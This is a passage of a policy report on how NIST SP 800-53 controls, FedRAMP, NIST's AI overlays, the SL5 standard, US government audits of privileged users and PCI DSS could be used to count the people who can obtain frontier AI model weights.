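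US federal agencies generally follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, which calls for measures from the SP 800-53 catalogue, according to MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report*. Private companies can use the catalogue voluntarily, but some have to follow it, or a standard derived from it, because they sell cloud services to agencies or hold sensitive government information under contract. An AI developer that does neither is free to ignore it. Even a developer with such a contract might store its weights on machines that the contract doesn't cover.

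### Controls, enhancements and blanks

NIST calls each main entry in SP 800-53 a control. Control AC-2 (AC stands for "access control") covers account management and requires an organization to decide who may use a system, approve new accounts and close old ones. An enhancement adds to a control and has its own number in parentheses, so AC-2(7) is the seventh enhancement of AC-2.

Many entries contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. AC-6(5), for example, begins "Restrict privileged accounts on the system to" and leaves the organization to fill in the personnel or roles. One developer could fill the blank with "the four members of the storage team" and another with "engineering staff". The blanks allow NIST to write one catalogue for organizations as different as tax offices, hospitals and weapons laboratories.

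A companion document, SP 800-53B, sets out three baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would cause low, moderate or high damage. An organization picks the baseline that fits its system and then adjusts it.

### Who counts as privileged

NIST's glossary defines a *privileged user* as one who is "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to carry out security-relevant functions that are off limits to ordinary users. The wording comes from a 2015 glossary for national security systems. The entry also gives almost identical versions from SP 800-53, the contractor standard SP 800-171 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so organizations that follow any of these publications start from nearly the same definition.

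The word "authorized" limits this definition to users who have permission. It covers the three operators at Ana's company, who have permission to administer the storage, but not an employee who has learned a colleague's administrator password.

AC-2(7) covers privileged accounts. Its explanatory text defines privileged roles as roles that the organization defines and that let people perform "certain security-relevant functions" that ordinary users are not authorized to perform. Its examples are managing encryption keys, managing accounts, and administering databases, systems, networks and websites. The text does not limit privileged roles to these examples.

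An organization that adopts AC-2(7) also chooses whether to grant privileges by role or by attributes of the user or system. A completed entry may reveal little to an outsider. For example, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2(7) Privileged User Accounts* (2025) specifies a role-based scheme and repeats NIST's examples, but doesn't identify which of the university's own roles are privileged.

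### The rules on least privilege

AC-6 is the control for least privilege. Its enhancements apply that rule to privileged users in particular, and several produce records that could help count the people with access to model weights.

| Entry | What the organization has to do | What it fills in | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2(7) | Manage and monitor privileged accounts | Whether access depends on roles or attributes | None |
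| AC-6 | Apply least privilege | Nothing | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(1) | Authorize access to security functions and security-relevant information | Who gets access, and to what | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(5) | Restrict privileged accounts | Who may have one | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(6) | Bar outside users from privileged access | Nothing | None |
| AC-6(7) | Review privileges and remove those no longer needed | How often, and for which roles or classes of user | Moderate, high |
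| AC-6(9) | Log the use of privileged functions | Nothing | Moderate, high |

AC-2(7) contains the catalogue's best account of privileged roles, but it is in none of the baselines, so an organization could apply the whole high baseline without it. AC-6(1) has more effect in practice. The reference site STIGViewer lists it in the moderate and high baselines.

Under AC-6(1), the organization decides who may use its security functions and who may see security-relevant information. NIST's examples of security functions include creating accounts, setting permissions, choosing which events to log and configuring intrusion detection. Its examples of security-relevant information include firewall rules, details of encryption keys and lists of who has access. Neither set of examples includes model weights.

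Weights don't generally fit NIST's broader description of security-relevant information either. Elsewhere in the catalogue, NIST describes it as information that could make a system's security functions fail. Altering a chatbot's weights wouldn't normally disable a security function such as a firewall. The weights of a model that supervises staff or other software might qualify, since someone who altered them could disable the supervision. A developer could then have to treat the weights of a small monitoring model as security-relevant, but not those of its most dangerous model.

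AC-6(6) bars outside users from privileged access. NIST counts contractors, guest researchers and people on loan from other organizations as insiders if the organization gives them a status equivalent to an employee's. This definition makes it clear how to treat a contractor who works alongside the staff, but it is less helpful for a cloud provider's administrators. If a developer defines its system to exclude the physical machines, it can report that no outsiders have privileged access even though those administrators run the hardware.

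The reviews under AC-6(7) should produce a dated record of the privileges that people still need, but the organization chooses how often to hold them and whom to include. With a yearly review, a researcher who left a project in February might keep her access until the following January. The audits in the EU's code of practice are stricter on this point because they take place every six months.

AC-6(9) has no blank for the organization to fill in, but it applies only to privileged functions. If Ana opens the weights from her daily account, that isn't obviously a privileged function, so AC-6(9) may not require a log entry. A developer can still choose to log every time someone opens the files, but it would do so under a different part of the catalogue, where it again chooses which events to record.

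### What an assessor examines

SP 800-53A is the companion guide for checking the controls. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test systems. AT&T's *Apx M14 Access Control High Impact* (2018), a checklist based on an older edition, gives an idea of the evidence for AC-2. The assessor examines:

- the list of active user and system accounts
- the list of employees who recently left
- the list of accounts recently disabled
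- system records of user IDs and their last login dates
- the access policy, the procedures for managing accounts and the system's security plan

The assessor also interviews the people who manage accounts. Comparing the list of people who have left with the list of active accounts shows which accounts the organization has failed to close. If nobody has logged in to an account for a year, its owner may not need it.

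This evidence would give an auditor a good start on counting accounts. It is less useful for counting people, because NIST lets organizations use shared accounts, which RAND would ban, under conditions they set themselves. AC-2 requires organizations that use shared accounts to have a process for changing the password when somebody leaves the group. If Ana's company keeps a membership list for that purpose, an auditor could use it to count the operators.

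The larger problem is that the assessor checks the organization against a requirement whose blanks the organization filled in itself. If a developer restricts privileged accounts to "engineering staff" and every such account belongs to an engineer, the developer passes. The assessor has no standard for deciding that 400 engineers are too many, and no duty to publish the number.

Assessments for SP 800-171 also vary. NIST allows organizations and assessors to customize the procedures, and either an independent third party or the government can carry out the assessment. The customer decides how deep and broad it is. Two developers could both pass even if an assessor tested the first developer's systems and only sampled the second's paperwork.

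### One workforce, three counts

Imagine three developers with identical systems. Each has 60 technical staff, and nobody does more than one of these jobs:

| Job | People | Able to obtain the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who read the weights from ordinary accounts | 35 | Yes |
| Account administrators who could grant themselves access | 8 | Yes |
| Administrators of the machines that store the weights | 6 | Yes |
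| Administrators of the office network | 6 | No |
| Managers of encryption keys who can't reach the encrypted files | 5 | No |

At each of the three developers, 49 people could obtain the weights by themselves. The first developer defines its privileged roles as account management and key management, and reports 13 privileged users. The second follows NIST's examples, adds both groups of administrators, and reports 25. The third also creates a privileged role for researchers who read the weights, and reports 60.

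NIST's requirement leaves the roles to the organization. An assessor might still object to the first list because NIST's examples include system administration, but those examples appear in the explanatory discussion, not in the requirement itself. The counts of 25 and 60 are therefore both easy to defend. The third developer only used a wider definition, but a reader who saw the counts side by side would think it had been careless with access.

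The count of 25 is also a poor guide to who could steal the weights, because it includes 11 people who can't obtain them alone and leaves out 35 who can. If the three developers agreed to use NIST's examples, their counts would match, but all three would have the same errors.

NIST's rules can make the mismatch systematic. AC-6(2) requires people with access to security functions to use a non-privileged account for their other work. Reading the weights is part of Ana's research, so she would do it from her daily account, which NIST would call non-privileged. If she gave up the storage account, she would no longer be a privileged user, but she could still copy every file.

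By contrast, an office network administrator can change firewall rules but may have no way to reach the weights.

The definition suits its original purpose. A hostile administrator can disable alarms, create false accounts and erase evidence, so an organization needs to know who could do that. But someone who already has permission to read the weight files may be able to steal them without doing any of those things.

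### A wider reading in SP 800-171

SP 800-171, the contractor standard that NIST derived from the catalogue, gives some support to counting researchers as privileged users. CSF Tools' *Least Privilege — Privileged Accounts*, which reproduces the text of the third revision, describes privileged accounts as having "elevated privileges to access resources" that other accounts can't use. Security functions are only one kind of resource in this description, and weights that only 35 people may open could reasonably be another.

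However, the same passage describes these accounts as typically belonging to system administrators or super users, and the glossary definition still refers to security-relevant functions. A developer could cite SP 800-171 to support either counting its researchers as privileged users or leaving them out.

The two programmers who maintain the pipeline at Ana's company are another borderline case. SP 800-53's examples of privileged functions include creating accounts, managing encryption keys and bypassing security measures. According to CSF Tools' *Least Privilege — Privileged Functions*, SP 800-171 adds installing patches and changing a system's configuration. The programmers are privileged if redirecting the pipeline's copies counts as a configuration change, but they may not be if they do it by editing ordinary program code.

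NIST recognizes this danger in AC-6(8), which covers software that runs with more privileges than its users have. Those users may indirectly get more access than the organization assigned them, which is close to what happens with the pipeline. But AC-6(8) restricts the software and doesn't count its users as privileged.

A developer could use AC-2 to count who has access to the weights without defining "privileged". That control requires an organization to specify the authorized users of a system, the members of each group and role, and the access that each account has. A developer that did this thoroughly would already have a record of every account with permission to read the weights, privileged or not. AC-3(7), on role-based access, requires the organization to define which users may assume each role, so the count could also include people who can request temporary access but don't currently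 have it. An auditor would then need to match accounts to people and look for ways to reach the weights that are missing from the records.

### FedRAMP fills in some blanks

An overlay could stop developers from choosing different definitions, because it can set the values that SP 800-53 leaves to each organization, and those values then apply to everyone who uses the overlay. FedRAMP already does this for cloud companies that sell to federal agencies.

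FedRAMP's *Access Control* gives these values:

| Enhancement | Blank | FedRAMP's value |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6(1) | Individuals and roles to authorize | None listed |
| AC-6(1) | Security functions | All functions not publicly accessible |
| AC-6(1) | Security-relevant information | All such information not publicly available |
| AC-6(2) | Security functions or information that require separate accounts | All security functions |

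These FedRAMP values remove some of a company's freedom. A cloud provider can't let ordinary accounts change the audit settings by deciding that this isn't a security function. Two providers with the same system should therefore have more similar lists of sensitive functions than if they had filled in the blanks themselves. But FedRAMP lists no value for who may have access, so one provider could authorize five people and another 500.

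The value "all functions not publicly accessible" is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it covers anything that the public can't do, which would include reading unreleased weights and also booking a meeting room on the company's internal website. A count on that basis would include nearly the whole staff. If it means only security functions that the public can't use, it leaves out the 35 researchers again. The value for AC-6(2) does include the word "security", so FedRAMP may have chosen broader wording for AC-6(1) deliberately, or may have seen no difference. (Its listing also attaches the broader value to functions in hardware, though NIST's blank covers software and firmware too.)

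FedRAMP's value for AC-6(8) could be more useful for weights. It applies the restriction to all software except what the provider has explicitly documented. A developer that used this value would have to document any pipeline that runs with more access than its users have. An auditor could then review the exceptions and ask who can run or edit each program.

FedRAMP shows that an overlay can standardize how competing companies fill in a blank that NIST SP 800-53 leaves to each organization. The choice of blank matters, because a common list of security functions makes companies' permissions more alike but doesn't make their counts of people comparable.

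### NIST's overlays for AI developers

NIST began its own AI overlays in 2025 under the name COSAiS, short for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. It renamed the project COSIS on 20 October 2026 because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, four for organizations that use or adapt AI systems and one covering security controls for developers. The project page lists model weights among the components the overlays may address.

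NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* confirms that an overlay can set values for the blanks in SP 800-53. For developers, however, NIST describes only a mapping from SP 800-53 to two of its other publications: SP 800-218A, which identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security and good practices for protecting them, and the draft AI 800-1, which covers managing misuse. NIST adds that this work depends on resources. A mapping could help developers find the relevant controls without filling in any of the blanks.

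NIST first aimed to publish a draft of one overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it published an annotated outline instead, for discussion at a workshop. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned a series of five reports, including IR 8605C, the overlay for developers. It expected to publish drafts of the first two reports by the end of June 2026 and drafts of the others during 2026 and 2027, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. As of October 2026, the project page still lists the January outline but no draft of IR 8605C.

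The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will need repair, so it is only indirect evidence of what NIST will give developers. Its sample entry for AC-6 sets no parameter, but AC-6 itself has no blank to fill. The outline's lists of controls, which NIST calls incomplete, omit both AC-2 and the AC-6 enhancements that have blanks. NIST assumes that organizations have already applied the moderate baseline and filled in its blanks with their own values. So far, NIST's AI overlays have not filled in the blanks on accounts and privileged users.

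NIST rewrote its explanation of AC-6, the least-privilege control, in a way that suits weights better. NIST wants organizations to identify the minimum access that users, services, models and pipelines need, so that only appropriate people can reach the model. It applies least privilege to AI agents as well as people. It also suggests giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity, and restricting service accounts to particular datasets and parts of the model. A developer that followed this advice would have much better records of which programs can open its weights, but would still decide for itself which people count as privileged.

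The outline also includes a blank that NIST fills only partly. NIST proposes scanning systems for weaknesses when they go into use, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The first two occasions are the same for everyone, but each organization chooses its own intervals. If NIST filled the blank in AC-6(5) with a value such as "personnel with an organization-defined need for weight access", each developer would still decide who needs access, and developers' counts would be no more comparable than before.

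### The SL5 documents

A separate group has started an overlay specifically for frontier AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary version for developers that want to reach Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's levels. The group worked with security staff from AI companies, and the acknowledgments list people at Anthropic and OpenAI, though being listed doesn't imply that they endorse the text.

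The standard by Thiergart and colleagues places systems that need direct access to the weights of designated models, for training or for research into their inner workings, inside "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single physical site, runs only code that has passed testing, and limits how much data can leave. The standard also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels by their access to those models and to critical infrastructure. Anyone who enters the most restricted areas without an escort needs the top level, and nobody may be there alone.

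This could be a better basis for a count than NIST's privileged roles. A researcher who works inside an enclave would count because of what she can access, even if she can't create an account or change a firewall rule. The list of people at the top level would also be short and easy to audit from clearance and entry records. Its length wouldn't exactly match the number of people with weight access, because the restricted areas hold the rest of the developer's isolated network as well as the enclaves.

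Each developer would still designate which models need this protection. If one designated only its newest model and another its last four, their counts would differ even if the same number of staff worked on each model. Thiergart and colleagues focused on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and left a detailed comparison with existing government requirements to later versions. Their overview of the standard doesn't set a maximum number of people or a common list of privileged roles.

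The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for selecting controls, starts from the US Defense Department's rules for cloud providers that handle secret information. Those rules combine FedRAMP's high tier with three other sets of requirements, each of which overrides the ones before it, so FedRAMP's values would remain only where none of the other three changed them. The catalog then makes its own selections and adds new controls. It also offers developers optional overlays based on further assumptions, including one that treats AI as an insider threat. Two more options are called "Placeholder 3" and "Placeholder 4", so the work is unfinished. The catalog's introduction gives no value for any AC-2 or AC-6 blank.

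### What a useful overlay would contain

An overlay could make weight access a privileged function. The 35 researchers would then become privileged users, and the rules on restricting, reviewing and logging would all apply to them. But the privileged-user count would mix people who can read the weights with people who run the office network. Researchers would also need separate accounts for ordinary work, and a training program that constantly opens the weights might flood the logs.

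A simpler solution is available in AC-6(7), which lets an organization review "roles or classes of users" without calling them privileged. An overlay could define one class for everyone and use existing entries to support it:

| Entry | Possible value |
|---|---|
| AC-6(7), whose privileges to review | Everyone who, acting alone, could obtain a copy of the weights or grant that ability |
| AC-6(7), how often | Every three months, and after any change to the systems that store the weights |
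| AC-3(7), who may assume a role | Named people, including those who may request temporary access |
| AC-2(9), when to allow shared accounts | Never for accounts that open the weights |

This class would contain the same 49 people at each of the three imaginary developers, whatever their job titles. An auditor could check the permissions directly, but would still need judgment and some testing to decide who could obtain a copy on their own. The overlay would also have to say which models it covered and how to treat a cloud provider's staff, or developers would decide both for themselves.

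Good wording alone wouldn't get organizations to use an overlay. Under NIST's early plans for its overlays, organizations could borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as applied to them. Cloud companies follow FedRAMP's values because they want to sell to federal agencies. An AI developer would need a similar reason, such as a law or a large customer's contract, to count its people in the same way as its competitors.

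## US government attempts to count privileged users

In the 2010s, US government agencies twice came under pressure to count their privileged users and reduce the number. The first effort was at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, after its contractor Edward Snowden copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents in 2012 and 2013. The second was at civilian agencies, during a month-long security drive in 2015. The government did not disclose how far the number fell in either case. It blacked out the NSA's figures when it released an audit of the first effort, and the White House gave no totals when it announced the results of the second.

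### The NSA's missing starting number

In June 2013 the NSA began a program called Secure the Net, which came to include 40 measures. Two of them were to reduce the number of people with privileged access and the number of data transfer agents, who are allowed to use removable media to move data on or off the agency's systems. Data transfer agents are the closest equivalent to the people allowed to copy model weights, a group RAND would limit to 20.

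Congress ordered the audit reported in the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). From 40 measures, the auditors chose the seven they thought mattered most for security, and they visited four sites. They found that the NSA had carried out two measures effectively and two partially. The three failures were both reductions and the software for monitoring privileged users. The redacted version came out in June 2017, according to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* (2017). TechTarget reported that a New York Times journalist had sued to get it.

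According to its own documents, the NSA finished reducing its number of privileged users in July 2013, a month after the program began. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General repeatedly asked how many there were before the cut, how many there were after it and how many people had lost access. Officials couldn't document any of the three figures. The NSA had reported a total to the Director of National Intelligence's office in June 2013, but it came from a manually kept spreadsheet that staff no longer had.

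According to its deputy chief information officer, the NSA took privileged access away from some users, whom it picked arbitrarily. Between July and September 2013, those users had to explain by email why they should get it back. This gave the agency a baseline number of privileged users. The auditors thought the agency should then have reduced that number, but it presented the baseline itself as the reduction. Once people began to re-enroll, the number of privileged users rose steadily.

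If an agency makes its privileged users reapply for access without first listing them, an auditor can't tell how many lost it. Suppose the agency guesses that it has 1,000 privileged users and approves 700. It removed 300 people if the guess was right, 500 if it actually had 1,200, and nobody if it had only 700.

The NSA's records of data transfer agents were no better. Its manually kept list became corrupted in the months before the Snowden leak, and afterwards officials could give only an estimate, which they admitted they couldn't support. In January 2014 the agency required everyone who wanted to be a data transfer agent to apply. By March it had received fewer applications than its estimate of the old total, so it declared that it had reduced the number of agents. The number of approved agents rose over the next 12 months. The deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the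 purpose had been to overhaul how the NSA vetted agents, not to have fewer of them.

The auditors couldn't get a report on earlier periods, so they reconstructed part of this history from emails that happened to contain statistics. Motherboard suspected that the NSA was hiding how many people had such access. The auditors blamed the failures on poor planning, because officials had made decisions in working groups without recording the discussions. Either explanation could account for the lost lists.

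The NSA's chief information officer replied that the agency had needed to act fast after the leak and had taken a "tactical and reactionary" approach. Urgency is a fair reason for removing access before anyone had a careful count, but it doesn't explain why nobody saved a copy of the spreadsheet.

### A reduction before a definition

The NSA also reported reducing its number of privileged users before it had settled who counted as one. It supposedly finished the reduction in July 2013, but it did not finish counting its system administrators, who are privileged users, until August 2013. It sorted administrators into tiers in December 2014. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General takes its definition of privileged access from an NSA policy of January 2016, which describes such access as a higher level than normal processes and system operations need.

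By then the records had improved, and the NSA could give the auditors a list of its privileged users. The auditors judged the data reliable enough to establish a given user's level of access, but this doesn't show that the list included every privileged user, which is harder to test.

The auditors noted in a footnote that one person could be both a data transfer agent and a privileged user, so adding the two totals could count that person twice. Adding RAND's three caps could likewise count one person more than once.

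### The 2015 sprint

On 12 June 2015 Tony Scott, the federal government's chief information officer, began a 30-day "Cybersecurity Sprint". Agencies had to patch serious weaknesses, tightly limit the number of privileged users, and require more people to log in with a smart card or another strong method instead of a password alone.

Scott announced the results in the White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century*. The share of privileged users with strong logins at civilian agencies had risen from 33 percent to nearly 75 percent. He wrote only that agencies "are reducing" the number of privileged users. JD Supra's *White House Cyber Sprint Results Are In* noted that the results did not cover this goal.

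The percentages can't replace the missing totals. An agency with 1,000 privileged users, 330 of whom have strong logins, could reach 75 percent by giving cards to another 420. It could also reach 75 percent without issuing any cards, by removing privileged access from 560 of the people who lacked one, since 330 is 75 percent of the remaining 440. That would cut its privileged users by more than half, but the agency would report the same improvement in both cases. It would also report the same improvement if it only reclassified those 560 people as ordinary users and left their access unchanged.

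The government-wide figures also left out the Defense Department, on the grounds that its size could change the overall rate, and the intelligence agencies.

In October the Office of Management and Budget's *Cybersecurity Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2015) said agencies should continue to "inventory and validate privileged account scope and numbers" and should have as few privileged users as possible. A footnote, using wording from the 2015 FISMA metrics (questions that agencies answer under the main federal information security law), defines a privileged user as "a network account with elevated privileges", typically one that belongs to an administrator.

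Under this definition, each account is a user. Ana's company would have two privileged users, her storage account and the operators' shared login, or three if the pipeline's service account counts. Four people can log in to these accounts. If the three operators each had their own login, which would be safer, the company would report two more privileged users.

Counting accounts suits the sprint's main goal, because every privileged account needs a strong login, but it is not a sensible way to judge the risk of betrayal. The term "network account" may also be too narrow, since someone reading it literally could leave out an administrator account that exists only on one isolated machine. The NSA had a separate category for people who administer standalone systems.

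### Interior's 4,728 privileged users

Section 406 of the *Cybersecurity Act of 2015*, which the U.S. Congress passed in December 2015, defines a privileged user as "a user who has access to system control, monitoring, or administrative functions". This definition depends on access, while NIST's depends on authorization, so an employee who has learned an administrator's password would arguably count under section 406. A researcher who can only read weights would not count under either definition. Section 406 focuses on people, while the U.S. Code's *Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement* provisions refer to "each user account with elevated privileges", so federal law uses both people and accounts as units.

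Section 406 required a report from the inspector general, or internal watchdog, of every agency with national security systems or systems that give access to personal information. The inspectors general had 240 days to describe, among other things, how their agencies controlled privileged users' access, but they didn't have to report how many privileged users there were.

The Department of the Interior reported 4,728 privileged users and 71,290 general users on 31 March 2016, or roughly one privileged user for every 15 general users, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of Federal Computer Security at the U.S. Department of the Interior* (2016).

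The inspector repeated the figure the department had reported and didn't explain how the department had counted. Someone who administered three systems might count once or three times. The department also relied on 16 contractor systems that gave access to personal information, and the total may or may not include the contractors' administrators.

The records behind the number may also have been unreliable. The inspector checked the security documents for nine of the department's 88 systems with personal information, and eight fell short of NIST's minimum because the department was following an outdated edition of SP 800-53. Those eight lacked controls restricting privileged accounts to specific personnel, which is the purpose of AC-6(5). KPMG, the department's outside auditor, had already found in 2014 and 2015 that the department had no documented process for granting and removing access,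 was slow to close inactive accounts and hadn't carried out and documented regular account reviews.

These weaknesses could make the count of 4,728 too high, if it included old accounts that nobody had closed, or too low, if it missed general users who had acquired privileged functions without anyone recording it. The department had reported in September 2015 that all its systems required strong logins from privileged users, but the accuracy of that report depends on how well the department knew who those users were.

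The other inspectors' reports contained little to compare with Interior's number. *DoD's Policies, Procedures, and Practices for Information Security Management of Covered Systems* (2016), by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, summarized policies from ten parts of the department and stated that the office had not conducted an audit or assessment. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the department required strong logins for privileged users on its unclassified systems and on some of its national security systems. The inspector general made no recommendations, which Homeland Security Today attributed to a lack of specific criteria.

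### Systems that nobody had listed

A good definition of privileged users won't help an agency that doesn't know which systems it has. In its section 406 report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General recommended that the commission keep an agency-wide inventory of its national security systems. The Department of Transportation's inspector general sampled 73 of 162 computer systems and also examined one national security system. FCW's *IGs* (2016) reported that most of the sampled systems had proper access policies but that the national security system had none.

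The NSA had a similar problem years after the Snowden leak. *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), a heavily redacted follow-up audit by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, recommended that the agency "identify and validate the number and location of all enclaves", meaning networks that stand alone or are separated from the rest by a firewall. It also recommended identifying every desktop computer on the NSA's network. If the agency had overlooked an enclave, it could easily have overlooked the enclave's administrators too.

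Civilian agencies had to count privileged accounts before many of them had a reliable list of their machines. When the Office of Management and Budget issued its plan in October 2015, the Department of Homeland Security was still installing tools to give agencies a more accurate inventory of their hardware and software. An AI developer with untracked copies of its weights would also have to count privileged users without a complete list of what they can access.

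### Better definitions or better records

Some of these failures came from unclear definitions, but a perfect definition would have done nothing for the NSA's lost spreadsheet.

| What went wrong | Would a better definition have prevented it? | What else was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA had no documented starting number | No | A dated list, saved before anyone lost access |
| The NSA lost one hand-kept list, and another became corrupted | No | Backups, and a system that can reproduce past lists |
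| The FISMA metrics treated accounts as users | Yes | Records that match each account to the people who use it |
| The NSA's two groups overlapped | Yes, with a rule to count each person once | The same personal identifier on both lists |
| Agencies and the NSA lacked full inventories of their systems | Only in part, by stating which systems to cover | A search for systems and copies missing from the inventory |
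| The sprint results gave percentages without totals | No | A duty to report the total as well |

Neither remedy would have been enough without the other. If the FISMA metrics had defined privileged users as people, an agency with shared logins would still have needed a list of the people who could use each one. If the NSA had kept its June 2013 spreadsheet, the auditors would still have had to check whether it used the same definition as the later lists, because a change in definition could have caused part of any fall in the count.

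An AI developer can avoid that last problem by counting people under both definitions on the day it changes from one to the other. If it reports 60 people under the old definition and 85 under the new one, readers can see that the increase of 25 came from the new definition rather than from more people gaining access.

A developer that claims a reduction should also be able to account for every person who joined or left the list. Suppose 90 people could obtain the weights in January. By June, 12 had left the company, 20 had lost their access and 15 had gained it, which leaves 73. An auditor could check each group against employment records and the permission system, and test whether the 20 could still obtain the weights. The NSA's auditors couldn't make these checks for July 2013, because the agency couldn't document how many people it had removed.

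## PCI DSS: everyone who can reach the data environment

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires a business that takes card payments to find every place where it keeps or sends card data before an assessor looks at who has access. By contrast, several of the agencies that tried to count privileged users in the 2010s had no full list of their own systems. The Council published the current version, 4.0.1, in June 2024 and invited comments on it in June and July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

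The standard protects two kinds of data. Cardholder data is the full card number, plus the holder's name, the expiration date and the service code if they appear with the number. Sensitive authentication data covers PINs, the three- or four-digit security code and the full contents of the magnetic stripe or chip. A business may store card numbers if it makes them unreadable, for example by encrypting them. Only card issuers and companies that support them may keep sensitive authentication data after a payment is authorized.

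The Council writes the rules, but the payment brands and acquirers, the banks that process card payments for merchants, decide who has to follow them. Mastercard, for example, runs its own compliance program, called Site Data Protection. Mastercard's *Semiannual PCI Newsletter* (2024) announced that more businesses could qualify for its exemption from validating their compliance.

### A boundary that follows the data

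The standard applies first to the cardholder data environment, which consists of the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data, and any systems with unrestricted connections to them. It also applies to people, processes and systems outside that environment that could affect the data's security. A weight environment could have the same structure:

| Within the scope of PCI DSS | Equivalent for model weights |
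|---|---|
| People, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data | The storage that holds the weights, the machines that train and run the model, and the people who work with them |
| Systems with unrestricted connections to those systems | Laptops and servers that can connect freely to the training cluster |
| People, processes and systems that could affect the data's security | Login servers, firewalls, code repositories and the tools that install software, with the people who run them |

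The last row settles a case that NIST's definition leaves open. The two programmers at Ana's company can't log in to the weights, but they maintain the pipeline that copies them. The PCI Security Standards Council lists code repositories and deployment tools among the systems in scope, so the programmers would be in scope too, whether or not anyone called them privileged.

A business can shrink its scope by separating the card data from the rest of its network, which the Council calls segmentation. Without adequate segmentation, the entire network is in scope. If an AI developer had 800 employees whose laptops could all connect freely to the machines that hold the weights, all 800 people would be in scope. If the developer moved the weights to an isolated network that 120 people could reach, and another 15 people ran its firewalls and login servers, the number would fall to 135. That drop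 would reflect a change in what people can do, which makes it much more meaningful than a drop caused by new job titles.

A system can be left out of scope only if an attacker who took it over still could not affect the security of the card data, and the assessor has to verify the separation. However, the Council acknowledges that whether segmentation is adequate depends heavily on the particular network. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same laptop is in scope.

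Every year, the business has to confirm its scope by identifying all the places where it holds card data, the routes the data takes and the systems connected to it, including backup sites. The scope can also grow between reviews. If an employee copies card numbers to a local drive, the drive comes into scope. If a customer sends a card number by an unexpected route, such as email, the business must either bring that route into scope or securely delete the data and stop it from happening again. Under the same rule for weights, a researcher who copied a checkpoint to her workstation would bring the workstation into scope, and the developer would have to count its administrators among the people who can reach the weights or delete the copy.

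The standard's rules on encrypted data also help decide whether a cloud provider's staff should count. A company that stores another business's encrypted card data but can't decrypt it may be able to leave the data out of its own scope, though it still has to control who can get into the storage. By the same principle, staff at a provider that only kept encrypted backups of a model might not count. Staff at a provider whose machines ran the model would be harder to exclude, because those machines need the weights in a usable form. The answer would depend on whether they could read the weights from a running machine, which is the question about cloud hardware that Habryka and his critics couldn't settle.

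### A loose definition that does little work

The PCI DSS glossary defines a privileged user as "Any user account with greater than basic access privileges". Under this definition, each account is a user, as in the 2015 federal metrics, so Ana's two accounts could be two privileged users. According to the entry, the extent of these privileges "can vary greatly depending on the organization", the job and the technology.

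Under this definition, each business decides what counts as basic access. At a developer where every engineer can read the weights, reading them could count as basic access, in which case it would not make any researcher a privileged user. At a developer that restricts reading to 35 people, those 35 have more than basic access. The first developer could therefore report fewer privileged users even though more people can read its weights. NIST gives organizations similar freedom by leaving blanks for them to fill in, but it also gives examples of privileged functions.

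Few of the access rules depend on whether a user is labelled privileged. Rule 7.2.2 applies to "users, including privileged users", and 7.2.4 covers all user accounts. A business that reclassified its administrators as ordinary users would still have to justify and review their access, unless it could show that they were outside the boundary.

### The rules that make lists

Seven rules would be useful for counting access to weights. They use several different units:

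| Rule | What the business must do | Unit | How the assessor tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2.1 | Design its access rules around jobs and least privilege | Job functions | Reads policies, interviews staff and checks the settings |
| 7.2.2 | Give each user only the access the job requires | Users, by job | Checks users' settings and interviews managers and the staff who assign access |
| 7.2.4 | Review all user accounts, including vendors' accounts, at least every six months | User accounts and their privileges | Reads the policy and the results of past reviews, and interviews those responsible |
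| 7.2.5 | Limit software's accounts to what the software needs | Application and system accounts | Examines the accounts' privileges and interviews those responsible |
| 7.2.6 | Let only the responsible administrators query stored card data directly | Administrators, and roles for everyone else | Reads policies, interviews staff and checks the query settings |
| 3.4.1 | Hide most of the card number from anyone who doesn't need it | Roles, each with a business reason | Reads the list of roles, then checks settings and actual screens or receipts |
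| 3.4.2 | Block copying of card numbers by remote access, except by authorized people | People, each with an authorization and a reason | Reads the list, checks the technical controls, observes the process and interviews staff |

The first two rules would require an AI developer to explain why people have access. Its access plan might state that interpretability researchers need to read the current model and that storage administrators need to move it. An auditor could then ask why someone in marketing has either permission. But neither rule limits how many people may hold a role that comes with access.

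Rule 7.2.3 produces better evidence because it requires an authorized person to approve each privilege. The assessor compares user IDs and their privileges with the documented approvals. For weights, an auditor could use the approvals as a second record to check against the permission system.

### From accounts to people

Rule 7.2.4 comes closest to requiring a full count of the people with access. It covers employees, outside vendors and accounts on third-party cloud services, and management has to acknowledge that everyone's access is still appropriate. It became mandatory after 31 March 2025. An AI developer that applied it to the environment holding its model weights would review every account used by a person twice a year.

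The resulting list would be too long to serve as a count of people who could take the weights, because it would include people who can log in to a monitoring system but can't open any files. It could also be up to six months out of date.

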